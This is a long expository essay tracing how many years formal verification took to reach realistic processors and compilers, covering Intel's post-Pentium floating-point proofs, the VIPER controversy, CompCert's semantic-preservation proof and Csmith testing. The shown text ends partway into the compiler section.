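# How long software and hardware took to become formally verifiable, and what that implies for machine learning

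## What does it mean to verify a system, and how is the wait measured?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a computer system meets its specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do. Most engineers instead rely on testing, in which they run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with the ones they expected. Testing leaves the inputs nobody tried unchecked, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows.

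The idea of proving programs correct is about as old as the modern computer. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces such proofs to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, and the first software tools for them to 1972. Yet realistic compilers and operating system kernels with machine-checked proofs appeared only in the 2000s, long after people had come to depend on such programs. The length of that wait, and the reasons it ended, bear on machine learning, where people now want comparable guarantees and mostly lack them. Measuring the wait requires a definition of "verified" and a rule for when the wait begins and ends.

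### A proof about a very small program

Consider a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. If c is the result, a full specification has three clauses, which must hold for every a and b:

- c ≥ a
- c ≥ b
- c = a or c = b

The last clause is necessary, even though it looks redundant. Without it, a function that always returned the largest number the machine can hold would satisfy the specification. *Getting Started with Dafny*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, includes a specification for the smaller of two numbers that at first omits the matching clause.

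Here is an implementation in the C programming language:

```
int max(int a, int b) {
    if (a - b > 0) return a;
    else return b;
}
```

A programmer might test the function on (3, 5), (7, 2), (−4, −9) and (6, 6). It returns 5, 7, −4 and 6, all correct. A proof must cover both branches for all inputs. The "else" branch returns b when the computed value of a − b is zero or less, so the proof must show that b ≥ a in that case. This follows immediately in school arithmetic. But a typical machine integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and on most hardware a result beyond that limit wraps round to the other end of the range. If a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −1,000,000,000, the true difference is 3,000,000,000, but the machine computes −1,294,967,296. The function then returns b, the smaller number, which violates the first clause, so no proof exists.

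About a quarter of all possible input pairs trigger the fault. The four tests missed it because people test with small numbers. Random testing would find this bug almost at once, but it could not establish that no others remained. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Replacing `a - b > 0` with `a > b` fixes the bug, and the proof then takes two lines. If a > b, the result is a, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise b ≥ a, the result is b, and the same holds.

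*Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()* (2024), a security advisory from Qualys, describes this mistake, comparing by subtraction, as extremely common. It also shows that passing such a comparison to the sorting routine in glibc, a standard C library, could corrupt memory when the machine ran low on memory. This affected every release from at least 1992 until the advisory appeared.

Whether the subtraction is a bug depends on what the minus sign means. A proof about a program therefore needs a semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what every program in a language, or every instruction of a processor, does. If the semantics has unlimited integers, the faulty function is correct, and a proof checker would accept a proof of that. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported the same sort of overflow in a well-known textbook program, a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved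 correct on paper and then tested. The bug was in the line that averages two positions, and it went unnoticed for two decades because exposing it took an array of roughly a billion elements. Bloch's suggested fix for C also had to be corrected, because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

### Three families of tools

Klein's *Operating System Verification* describes a trade-off found throughout the field: the more a logic can express, the less of the proving a machine can do without human help.

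Proof assistants are at the expressive end of the range. A proof assistant is a program, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, in which people write proofs for a machine to check. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking automatically and accepts only steps that the rules of the logic permit. Users can call on search procedures for routine steps, but they have to supply the argument itself. The two-number function needs only one case split, while a large system can take years of work. A common measure of this work is the proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof divided by the lines of the program verified. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports ratios of about 19 for the operating system kernel seL4 and a little over 5 for the C compiler CompCert. Human experts wrote those proofs, before language models became good at the job. A proof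 assistant can in principle handle any argument a person can formulate, but the work of writing proofs has limited its use in practice.

Model checking automates the proof by exploring every state of a finite model to see whether a property holds. If the property fails, the tool returns the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. A model checker could settle the two-number function for 4-bit integers by visiting all 256 pairs. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so thirty components with two states each already have about a billion combinations. Researchers have greatly extended the method's reach for systems with the right structure by merging equivalent states, discarding detail or representing whole sets of states by one formula. The limit remains, and for software with unbounded memory most of the interesting questions are undecidable, meaning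 that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Donaldson doubts that AI changes this much, since a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system has.

In a family of tools between the two, programmers annotate ordinary-looking code and an SMT solver proves that the code meets the annotations. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The programmer writes preconditions (what must hold before a function runs), postconditions (what must hold afterwards) and, for each loop, an invariant (a condition that every pass preserves). The tool translates the program and annotations into formulas for the solver. The official tutorial for Dafny, a language built this way, includes a function that returns x + y and x − y, with a postcondition that x lies strictly between the results. The tool correctly rejects it because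 y might be negative or zero. Adding the precondition 0 < y makes the proof succeed with no further help. A rejection does not always mean there is a bug, because the solver may have failed to find a proof of something true. According to the tutorial, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Solvers are also unstable, and renaming a variable can make a previously successful proof fail. Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon Web Services for whom this problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

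### The ladder of guarantees

"Verified" can describe theorems of very different strength. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, from AdaCore, a company that sells tools for the critical-software language SPARK, grades proofs in five levels from stone to platinum. Its silver level, which is a sensible lowest level for a general scale, requires proof that the program never crashes by dividing by zero, reading outside an array or hitting some other run-time error. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the program's answers are correct. A function that takes two numbers and always returns 0 would pass, whatever it was meant to compute. The gold level adds proof of selected integrity properties. One example from AdaCore's customers is proof that a program moves between states only as a given safety scheme permits.

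The next rung of the general ladder is functional correctness, the property that an implementation behaves as its specification says on every allowed input. AdaCore's platinum level corresponds to it. For large systems the proof usually takes the form of a refinement, a proof that every behaviour of a detailed system is also allowed by a more abstract description of it. The abstract description may leave choices open. The University of Maryland notes specify a function that returns some number from 0 up to but not including n; an implementation that always returns 0 refines that specification, and so does one that returns half of n. Compilers need the same latitude. The C standard permits several orders for evaluating an expression and a compiler picks one, so Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, starts from a one-way condition. If the source program S can never perform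 an undefined operation, then for every observable behaviour B of the compiled program C,

C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

where "⇓" means "can run with behaviour". The compiled program may do less than the source allows and never anything else.

Security properties are at a higher level. Many are statements about the specification, such as Klein's example that a user never gains access to a resource unless the policy grants it. A refinement proof carries such a property down to the code. Secrecy is harder. Suppose the two numbers are sealed bids. A functionally correct program outputs the higher one, but if its running time depends on the lower bid, someone who times the program learns something about that bid. The three clauses do not cover running time, so nothing proved from them rules out the leak.

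The top level consists of whole-system theorems, which join separately verified layers into one statement. If one proof shows that a C program meets its specification, and another shows that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program, then the compiled machine code meets the specification too. A verified processor extends the result to the hardware. Unlike separate proofs, the joined proof includes a machine check of each layer's assumptions about its neighbour.

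Every proof about a system depends on things it does not prove. These form the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold for the real system, such as the specification, the hardware model and the proof checker. Ringer and colleagues credit the concept to John Rushby's work on computer security in 1981. For the two-number function, the base contains the three clauses, the semantics of 32-bit arithmetic, the compiler, the processor and the checker. Some of these are less worrying than others. Proof checkers, for example, can be tiny, and one that the survey describes has under 2,700 lines of code. Klein considers the correctness of the proofs themselves essentially a solved problem and thinks most of the remaining danger lies in translating what people want into formulas. Using AI to write proofs doesn't change that danger, because a proof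 checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it but accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The lag of a system is the number of years from a stable abstraction to the first verified implementation realistic enough to use. A stable abstraction is an interface or standard that has stopped changing in ways that would invalidate a proof about it. Counting from a technology's invention would be unfair to the verifiers, who would have had to start again with each revision. In a 1979 critique that Donaldson quotes, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that a fanatic might spend years verifying a program "if he could be assured that the software would remain stable."

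The wait starts in the year the standard was published for a programming language or cryptographic algorithm, and in the year the instruction set froze for a processor. Operating system kernels seldom have either, so their wait starts with the first version whose design later versions keep. Where two starting years are defensible, the later one gives the main figure and the earlier one an upper bound.

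The wait ends at first verification, when the completed proof for the first realistic verified example of a kind of system is published. A machine must have checked the proof, and the proof must cover the implementation, which for software means at least the source code, and not just the design. The system must also be realistic in roughly Leroy's sense, meaning that it handles a language and a processor in common use for the purpose and performs well enough for production. Without this last condition, the wait for a verified compiler would have ended in 1972, before C was finished, when researchers mechanically verified a compiler for arithmetic expressions.

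Routine verification is the later point at which producers of such systems verify them as a matter of course. It is much harder to date because no publication marks it, so the evidence has to come from vendors' products and certifiers' requirements. Certificates can mislead, because even a product with the highest one may not have been verified in the sense used here. When Klein wrote, the top level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, required formal treatment of the high-level design but let developers connect the design to the code informally.

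C shows how much the length of the wait depends on the starting year. Ringer and colleagues date CompCert's breakthrough to 2006. Ritchie, who designed C, gives the candidate starting years in *The Development of the C Language* (1993).

| Start | What had settled | Years to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | The essentials of the language, in use for rewriting the Unix kernel | 33 |
| 1978 | The first widely available description, Kernighan and Ritchie's book | 28 |
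| 1989 | The American national standard | 17 |

By the rule above, the lag is 17 years. Counting from 1973 instead gives an upper bound of 33. The argument for 1973 is that the standards committee was conservative and, by Ritchie's account, made only one important change to the language itself. But C acquired new integer types, unions and enumerations between 1973 and 1980, so a proof about the C of 1973 would not have covered the language in use at the end of the decade. By 1982, even the 1978 book no longer described the language people were using.

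Even the 1989 standard defined C in prose, without the formal semantics that verifiers needed. Ritchie acknowledged that this left room for dispute over fine points. The CompCert project had to write its own semantics for a large subset of the language and settle questions the standard left open, including the result of a signed subtraction that overflows, as in the faulty function above.

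## How long did computer hardware take?

A processor's instruction set lists the operations that software can use and what each one does. Most desktop computers came to use x86, which began with Intel's 8086 chip in 1978. Intel's later processors added new instructions and kept the old ones working. Arithmetic with fractions has a separate standard, IEEE 754, from 1985. It covers floating-point numbers, which are stored as a string of digits and an exponent, and requires the result of a basic operation to be right to the last digit. Chip makers proved arithmetic circuits correct against IEEE 754 within about 14 years. Nobody has yet published a proof that a whole desktop processor correctly implements its instruction set.

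### Verified processors in the laboratory

Researchers first verified processors they had designed themselves. In *FM8501*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, Hunt (1985) proved that a design for a 16-bit processor implemented its instruction set, down to the level of gates, the elementary circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT. Bevier, Hunt and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of this kind for a practical microprocessor. The way Hunt had expressed the design made it impractical to manufacture, but a successor, the FM9001, solved that problem. *The FM9001 Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1994) reports that the company LSI Logic made working chips from the verified list of gates and connections, and that the chips matched the specification in every test. Neither processor marks the end of the period measured here, because the researchers devised the instruction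 sets along with the proofs and no outside software depended on them.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, developed the 32-bit VIPER processor for systems in which a fault could kill. Marketing literature advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. NASA commissioned a review, and in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found too little evidence that the gate-level design had been proved correct. Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge had worked on a proof of the upper levels in a proof assistant, but it was incomplete. The evidence for the lower levels came from simulation, whose coverage depended on test patterns from a hand-written program.

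The specification was incomplete too. VIPER halted if its memory failed to respond in time, an important safety feature, but the top-level specification could not express this because it did not represent time. It also defined addition as an operation on strings of bits without relating that operation to adding signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program adds two integers correctly.

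John Kershaw, who led the project, replied in the report's foreword that he remained confident in the design, and that strictly speaking nobody can claim a "proof" of any physical device, since devices wear out and break. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) described the controversy as a disagreement over what "proof" means. That description fits Kershaw's point about physical devices, but the reviewers were asking about the gate-level design, which is a mathematical object, and its proof was missing steps.

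### How symbolic simulation checks a circuit

Industry adopted symbolic simulation, which is closer to what chip engineers already did. They already simulated a circuit by feeding 0s and 1s into a software model of it and watching the outputs. In symbolic simulation, they feed in variables instead, so each output is a formula that they can compare with the specification.

O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, a talk on Intel's practice, introduces the method with an adder for two one-bit numbers, p and q. It has two outputs, a sum bit s and a carry bit c, and its specification is p + q = 2c + s. Suppose the designer builds it from these gates, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

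- c = p ∧ q
- r = p ∨ q
- s = r ∧ ¬c

The simulator passes the variables through the gates and gets s = (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q). The specification requires s to be 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is the formula (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q). It requires the carry, c, to be 1 when both inputs are 1, and the circuit's formula for c already matches. The two formulas for s look different, so the tool has to check whether they agree for all values of p and q.

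It can do so with a binary decision diagram, a representation that Randal Bryant made practical in 1986. The diagram tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order and merges identical parts. The circuit's formula reduces to q if p is 0 and to ¬q if p is 1. The specification's formula reduces to the same two results, so both have the same diagram. Every function has exactly one diagram for a given order of variables, so two formulas are equivalent exactly when their diagrams match.

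Suppose the designer had wired s to p ∨ q by mistake. For p = 1 the circuit would give 1 where the specification gives ¬q, so the two would differ exactly when p ∧ q holds. When a check fails, Intel's tool reports such a formula, so the engineer learns every failing input at once (Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2001, *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*).

Four ordinary tests can fully check a one-bit adder, but a single operation on two 80-bit floating-point numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. That is too many to test one by one, so the variables are necessary. Intel's version of the method, symbolic trajectory evaluation, also has a value X for "unknown". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes how engineers set every signal that should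 not matter to X. If the output still matches the specification, it will match whatever values those signals carry. This lets engineers check one operation inside a component with hundreds of thousands of lines of source code.

These techniques took time to accumulate. *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007) cites work on symbolic simulation from 1979, on model checking from 1981 and on symbolic trajectory evaluation from 1995. By then, researchers had also combined decision diagrams with model checking to create symbolic model checking, in which one diagram represents a whole set of states. The tool keeps adding the states reachable in one more step until it finds no new ones.

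Decision diagrams can grow too large to handle, so Jones and colleagues split the verification of one floating-point adder into several hundred cases, each with its own variable order. For multiplication, the diagrams grow exponentially with the width of the numbers under any variable order, so engineers have to verify a multiplier in pieces and combine the results in a theorem prover.

### The Pentium division error

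Intel's 1993 Pentium processor used a faster division method than its predecessor, producing two bits of the quotient per step. At each step the circuit looked up the next digit, a whole number from −2 to 2, in a table of 2,048 cells. Five cells wrongly held 0 instead of 2. Later digits can compensate for a slightly wrong digit, but not for a 0 in place of a 2. About one in nine billion random divisions reached a faulty cell.

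Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries while copying the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this, based on a microscope analysis of the chip's transistors. Sixteen entries were missing, eleven of them harmlessly, and the gaps followed a miscalculated boundary line. A copying mistake is unlikely to produce that pattern, so a mathematical error is the more convincing explanation.

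Intel had found the error in its Pentium chip in its own tests by the summer of 1994, and quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematician, Professor Nicely, noticed wrong results while studying prime numbers. No software update could correct an error in the silicon, and Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December, after IBM had stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed to replace the chips for everyone, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

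Formal verification tools were under development before the division error. According to O'Leary's chronology, Intel and an industry research consortium funded academic work on symbolic trajectory evaluation and on model checking for arithmetic from 1990 to 1994. But Intel formed its own research group only in early 1995, just after the recall, and Bar Kama and Kaivola date the company's focus on arithmetic proofs to the division error. The group began by verifying properties of individual blocks in the next processor, the Pentium Pro. After another bug turned up in that chip in 1997, the group verified the chip's complete floating-point unit, finishing in 1998. Production use of formal verification began in 1999.

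The error probably hastened adoption by prompting Intel to set up a permanent team for work that outside researchers had been doing, but it is hard to say by how much. AMD and IBM were also trying out proofs by 1996, but both had seen what the mistake cost Intel, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without it. Four years passed between the team's founding and production use, which suggests that the methods were not ready for routine work in 1994, however much Intel had been willing to spend.

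### From one divider to a whole component

Kaivola and Kohatsu, in *Proof Engineering in the Large* (2001), report on the divider of the Pentium 4. They explain the proof with a simplified algorithm that works like school long division in binary. To divide N by D, both at least 1 and less than 2, start with a quotient Q = 0 and a remainder R = N. On pass i, counting from 0, choose the digit q = 1 if R ≥ D and q = 0 otherwise. Add q·2⁻ⁱ to Q and replace R by 2(R − qD). The proof rests on an invariant that holds before every pass:

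N = Q·D + 2⁻ⁱ·R and R < 2D

The invariant holds at the start, when Q is 0 and R is N. Each pass preserves the equation because the remainder term decreases by the same amount that Q·D increases. Each pass also preserves the inequality. If R < D, the new remainder is 2R, which is less than 2D. Otherwise it is 2(R − D), which is less than 2D because R was less than 2D. After n passes, Q is therefore within 2¹⁻ⁿ of the true quotient. Choosing 0 where the rule requires 1 would leave a remainder of at least 2D and break the invariant, much as the missing table entries did in the Pentium.

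The real circuit was far more complicated, with over 7,000 one-bit storage elements and about twenty variants of division, remainder and square root. Kaivola and Kohatsu used symbolic simulation for the individual passes and a theorem prover to connect them. The proof for one variant took about 15,000 lines. Copying it twenty times would have meant maintaining 300,000 lines, so they restructured it into about 45,000 lines that covered all the variants. They spent more time rewriting proofs than writing them. The effort took two and a half person-years. It found no errors in the original design but caught a few in a later chip derived from it. The proof assumed that the rest of the processor sent the divider well-behaved signals, which the engineers tested but did not prove.

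Verifying the divider was one part of a larger programme. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (2003) reports about 14,000 specifications for the Pentium 4 and 18 critical bugs found before the first chips existed. Formal verification did not replace any of the usual testing.

Proofs saved so little testing because of how coverage-driven testing works. Engineers list every interesting scenario they can think of, then generate random inputs until all of them have occurred, hoping to also hit the scenarios they forgot. Even if the listed scenarios are proved correct, engineers still need to run them to reach the unlisted ones. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal et al., 2009) concluded that proof had to replace testing for a whole component.

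Intel chose the execution cluster of the Core i7 for formal verification. The cluster carries out the computations for all of the chip's more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary steps into which the processor breaks up its instructions. Intel kept simulation for early checks and for the chip as a whole, but dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. The work took about twenty person-years, with a team roughly as large as testing would have needed, perhaps slightly larger.

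Three bugs still reached the first chips, the fewest of any cluster, and full-chip tests caught two others that the proofs had missed. Two of the five were missed because the relevant proofs were unfinished. The other three involved incorrect specifications. In one of these, the design and its specification both reused material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so they matched even though both were wrong.

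Later processors took less effort to verify because Intel could reuse this work. According to O'Leary, many of Intel's arithmetic proofs descend from those for the Pentium 4, and the effort of verifying a design the first time matters less than the effort of verifying it again. In 2021, Bar Kama and Kaivola wrote that a typical execution cluster had over 5,000 microinstructions and that verifying it comprehensively was standard practice.

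### Other manufacturers, and the dates

AMD's early proofs were about algorithms more than circuits. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel*, verified the core of the division algorithm in the K5, AMD's rival to the Pentium. Russinoff, in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5*, verified the chip's square root, and AMD changed its microcode as a result. For the later K7, *Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* covers multiplication, division and square root. It starts from a register-transfer description, the kind of code engineers use to write a hardware design.

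IBM adopted formal verification more gradually. Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* (2010) describes an experiment on the POWER3 processor in 1996, then years in which formal verification was a side activity for specialists, and then the POWER7, on which formal tools found hundreds of bugs. O'Leary says that Centaur, a smaller maker of x86 processors, also had methods like Intel's.

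The starting date for floating-point hardware is therefore 1985. Intel finished its proof of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1998, 13 years later, and published an account in early 1999, after 14 years. Intel began routine verification with the Pentium 4 in 1999 and extended it to the execution datapaths of all its Core processors from 2005. IBM reached large-scale use about a decade after Intel began.

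### What remains unverified on a modern chip

Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, reports that before manufacture Intel runs the entire design through equivalence checking, a formal check which proves that the transistor-level circuit matches the register-transfer code. This check doesn't catch errors in the code itself, so the circuit will reproduce them. Seger notes that the steps from the architects' ideas to that code lack a solid formal link, and adds that the capacity of the tools has grown more slowly than the designs.

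The execution cluster is also only one of a core's four main components. The other three fetch and decode instructions, schedule them, and manage memory. Microcode, the chip's internal programs, is about as complex as any of them. Engineers have proved many properties of these parts, but have seldom proved them completely correct. O'Leary attributes this to the specifications, since arithmetic has clear mathematical ones but designers describe most other functions in English, tables and diagrams.

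Even a complete proof of functional correctness would have missed Spectre and Meltdown, vulnerabilities made public in 2018. Processors execute some instructions before they know whether the results will be needed or permitted, and discard the results if not. The discarded work can still affect timing and so leak secrets, as in the sealed-bid example. Bar Kama and Kaivola therefore also checked that the result of each microinstruction depends only on its own inputs. They found several cases in which the specification left part of a result undefined and the circuit could output data left over from an earlier operation.

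Chips still rarely work at the first attempt, despite the spread of formal tools. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, only 5% of respondents working on chips reported success with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. This is good evidence that the industry has not solved hardware correctness, but the figure is a poor argument against formal verification, because a first version can fail for reasons outside a logical proof, such as excessive power use, and the survey figure does not separate projects by how much they proved.

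Complete proofs are easier to achieve for small processors. Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the company lowRISC verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a 32-bit core for embedded devices. It extends a design for RISC-V, an open instruction set with a published formal model that AI-written proofs also use. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* reports that, for any stream of instructions, the core performs the same memory operations as its formal specification. The work began as a third-year undergraduate project, according to the University of Oxford. lowRISC has adapted the proof to the ordinary Ibex core, which the OpenTitan security chip uses.

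As of 2026, no whole x86 processor had been formally verified, 48 years after the 8086 was released. Counting from the 8086 somewhat overstates the wait, because much of the instruction set that today's software uses is newer than that chip.

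## How long did compilers take?

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it translates wrongly, a proof about the source code no longer holds for the program that runs. Researchers proved a compiler correct in 1967, before C existed, but for most of the next four decades they could do the same only for languages that few people used. The first realistic verified compiler for C, CompCert, appeared in 2006, 17 years after the 1989 C standard.

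### The first proof

*Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) gives a handwritten proof for a compiler whose source language has only constants, variables and addition. The target machine has four instructions and one special register, the accumulator. The instruction `li` puts a constant into the accumulator, `load` copies a register into it, `sto` copies it to a register, and `add` adds a register to it.

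The compiler takes an expression and a number t, where registers from t upwards are free for temporary results. A constant becomes one `li` and a variable becomes one `load`. For a sum, the compiler produces code for the left operand, stores the result in register t, produces code for the right operand using registers from t + 1 upwards, and adds register t. The expression x + 3 becomes:

```
load x
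sto  t
li   3
add  t
```

The theorem is that running the code leaves the expression's value in the accumulator and changes no other register below t. This is immediate for constants and variables. The proof for a sum assumes that the theorem holds for both operands. The code stores the left operand's value in register t. The code for the right operand changes only the accumulator and registers from t + 1 upwards, so the left value is still in t when the final `add` uses it.

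McCarthy and Painter hoped that computers would eventually check such proofs. Kaplan extended their method to programs like those written in Algol, an early programming language. In 1972, Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch carried out a compiler proof by machine.

### Why a usable compiler took so much longer

McCarthy and Painter's machine had no jump instruction, so it could not loop. They expected multiplication to need only one more case in the proof, but thought that assignments, conditionals and go-to statements would require "a complete revision of the formalism". Their theorem could compare values because an arithmetic expression always has one. A C program may run forever, exchange data with the outside world before it finishes, or perform an undefined operation, so a theorem about C has to compare whole behaviours. Its proof has to follow the steps of an execution, because a loop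 can run the same code any number of times.

Verifiers also needed a semantics for a real language. Ringer and colleagues say verified compilers for widely used languages came late mainly because those languages have large, complex semantics. C's semantics, for example, includes pointers, integers of several sizes and the layout of data in memory. A usable compiler also has to produce fast code. McCarthy and Painter's compiler stores the left half of every sum in memory, which is easy to prove correct but slow. To keep values in processor registers instead, a compiler has to analyze which values the program will need later, and that analysis has to be proved correct too.

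In between, progress came on smaller languages. *A Compiler for NQTHM* (Flatau, 1992) reported a machine-checked proof for a compiler whose source language was the logic of a theorem prover. *A Mechanically Verified Compiling Specification for a Realistic Compiler* (Dold, von Henke and colleagues, 2002) came closer, translating a subset of Lisp to binary code for a real processor, the Transputer. Its theorem was about the specification of the translation, and the Lisp subset was chosen for writing compilers.

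The final obstacle was proving a compiler correct, not building one. Leroy describes the techniques in CompCert as textbook material from the early 1990s. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of an American defence programme on verified vehicle software, attributes progress in proving to faster processors, better automation and the decision to develop code and proof together. CompCert was clearly developed this way. Leroy wrote its verified parts as functions in the proof assistant Coq, so he could reason about them directly instead of having to work out what an existing compiler's code meant. He then had Coq translate them into an ordinary programming language to run.

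### What CompCert's theorem states

In words, if a source program has a well-defined behaviour and CompCert successfully compiles it, the compiled program has the same behaviour. This is semantic preservation. A behaviour records whether the program stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation, together with all its input and output along the way. Write Comp(S) = OK(C) for "the compiler turns source program S into compiled program C", and Wrong for the set of behaviours that go wrong. Then, for all S and C and every behaviour B outside Wrong,

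Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B

This implication runs from source to compiled program, while the condition Leroy starts from runs the other way. He could reverse the condition because the languages he used are deterministic, meaning that a program has exactly one behaviour once its inputs are fixed, so a compiled program that has behaviour B has no other. The reversed statement is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program step by step.

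The theorem excludes programs that go wrong because an optimising compiler may remove the error. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs without trouble. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need.

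### One proof per pass

CompCert, as Leroy described it in 2009, compiles programs to assembly code in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Early passes make C's implicit operations explicit, and later ones optimise the program, assign its variables to registers and lay out its memory. Many of the intermediate languages differ only slightly, because Leroy found it more convenient to define another language, with its own semantics, than to treat it as a restricted form of an existing one.

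Constant folding shows what the proof of a pass involves. It replaces arithmetic on known numbers with the result, so that `y = (2 + 3) + x` becomes `y = 5 + x`. For expressions made of constants, variables and addition, define a function called fold:

- fold(n) = n for a constant n, and fold(x) = x for a variable x.
- fold(a + b) is the constant m + n if fold(a) is a constant m and fold(b) is a constant n.
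- Otherwise fold(a + b) = fold(a) + fold(b).

The pass is correct if fold(e) always has the same value as e, whatever values the variables hold. This is true for constants and variables because fold leaves them unchanged. For a + b, we assume it is true for a and b. If a and b fold to the constants m and n, those are their values, so a + b has the value m + n, which is what fold returns. Otherwise, fold returns fold(a) + fold(b), which has the same value as a + b because fold(a) has the same value as a and fold(b) has the same value as b.

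Leroy uses a simulation to extend a proof about expressions to running programs. The verifier first defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the transformed one. For constant folding, two states match if both programs have reached the same point and every variable has the same value in each. The verifier then shows that the programs start in matching states, and that whenever the original takes a step, the transformed program can perform the same input and output and reach a matching state. This holds for an assignment because both programs store the same value, and for a conditional because both take the same branch. Repeating the argument over a whole execution shows that both programs behave the same way.

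The proof depends on "+" meaning the same thing at compile time and at run time. Suppose the compiler adds with unlimited integers but the processor adds with 32-bit integers. The compiler would fold 2,000,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 to 3,000,000,000, but in the unfolded program the sum would wrap round to a negative number. The constant case of the proof would then fail, exposing the bug.

Other passes need subtler relations. Register allocation lets two variables share a register if the program never needs both at once. Requiring every variable to keep its value would rule out sharing, so Leroy requires it only for variables that the program may still read. Once he had found the right relation, he writes, the rest was a routine check of cases.

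Joining the passes is simple. If the first pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the second turns I into C, then S ⇓ B gives I ⇓ B, which gives C ⇓ B. Repeating this argument twelve more times covers the whole chain.

The complete development had 42,000 lines of Coq. Donaldson attributes about 6,000 to the compiler, 4,000 to the semantics of its languages and 32,000 to the proof. Leroy estimates that the work took about three person-years, not much more than Intel's engineers spent on the Pentium 4's divider. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, and 12% slower than GCC's code at its second optimisation level. That was fast enough for critical embedded software, the use Leroy had in mind.

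### Random tests of the guarantee

Csmith, a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs, provided an independent check. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011) compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a checksum of the program's variables. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and any dependence on 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

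Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for at least one.

CompCert had bugs too. One version compiled a function returning `-1 <= (1 && x)` so that it returned 0. The correct result is 1, because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which nobody had verified. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal semantics of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a rule that a number in the real instruction must fit into 16 bits. The proof was valid for a processor without that limit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, rejected the invalid instructions,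 so the error did not silently produce wrong programs.

CompCert's developers then moved more of the front end into the verified part. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 with Csmith and found no wrong-code bugs. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the tests did not cover all of C. CompCert also optimises less than competing compilers, so it has fewer opportunities for error. But this can't explain the whole difference, because Csmith found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off.

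The semantics of C remains a weak point because it can also be wrong. *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (2025), which relies on CompCert's semantics to verify cryptographic code, notes that this semantics has had small errors and may not match the official C standard.

CakeML, a compiler published in 2014 for a variant of the language Standard ML, further reduced the amount of unverified code. It includes a verified parser, and its developers ran the compiler on itself inside a proof assistant. This produced a binary with a proof that it implements the compiler, whereas CompCert relies on an unverified compiler to produce its own executable. Standard ML had a formal definition from 1990, revised in 1997. CakeML came 24 years after the original definition and 17 years after the revision, the same interval as for C. A mathematical definition on paper evidently did not make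 the wait short, although far fewer people needed a verified compiler for ML.

### Checking each compilation instead

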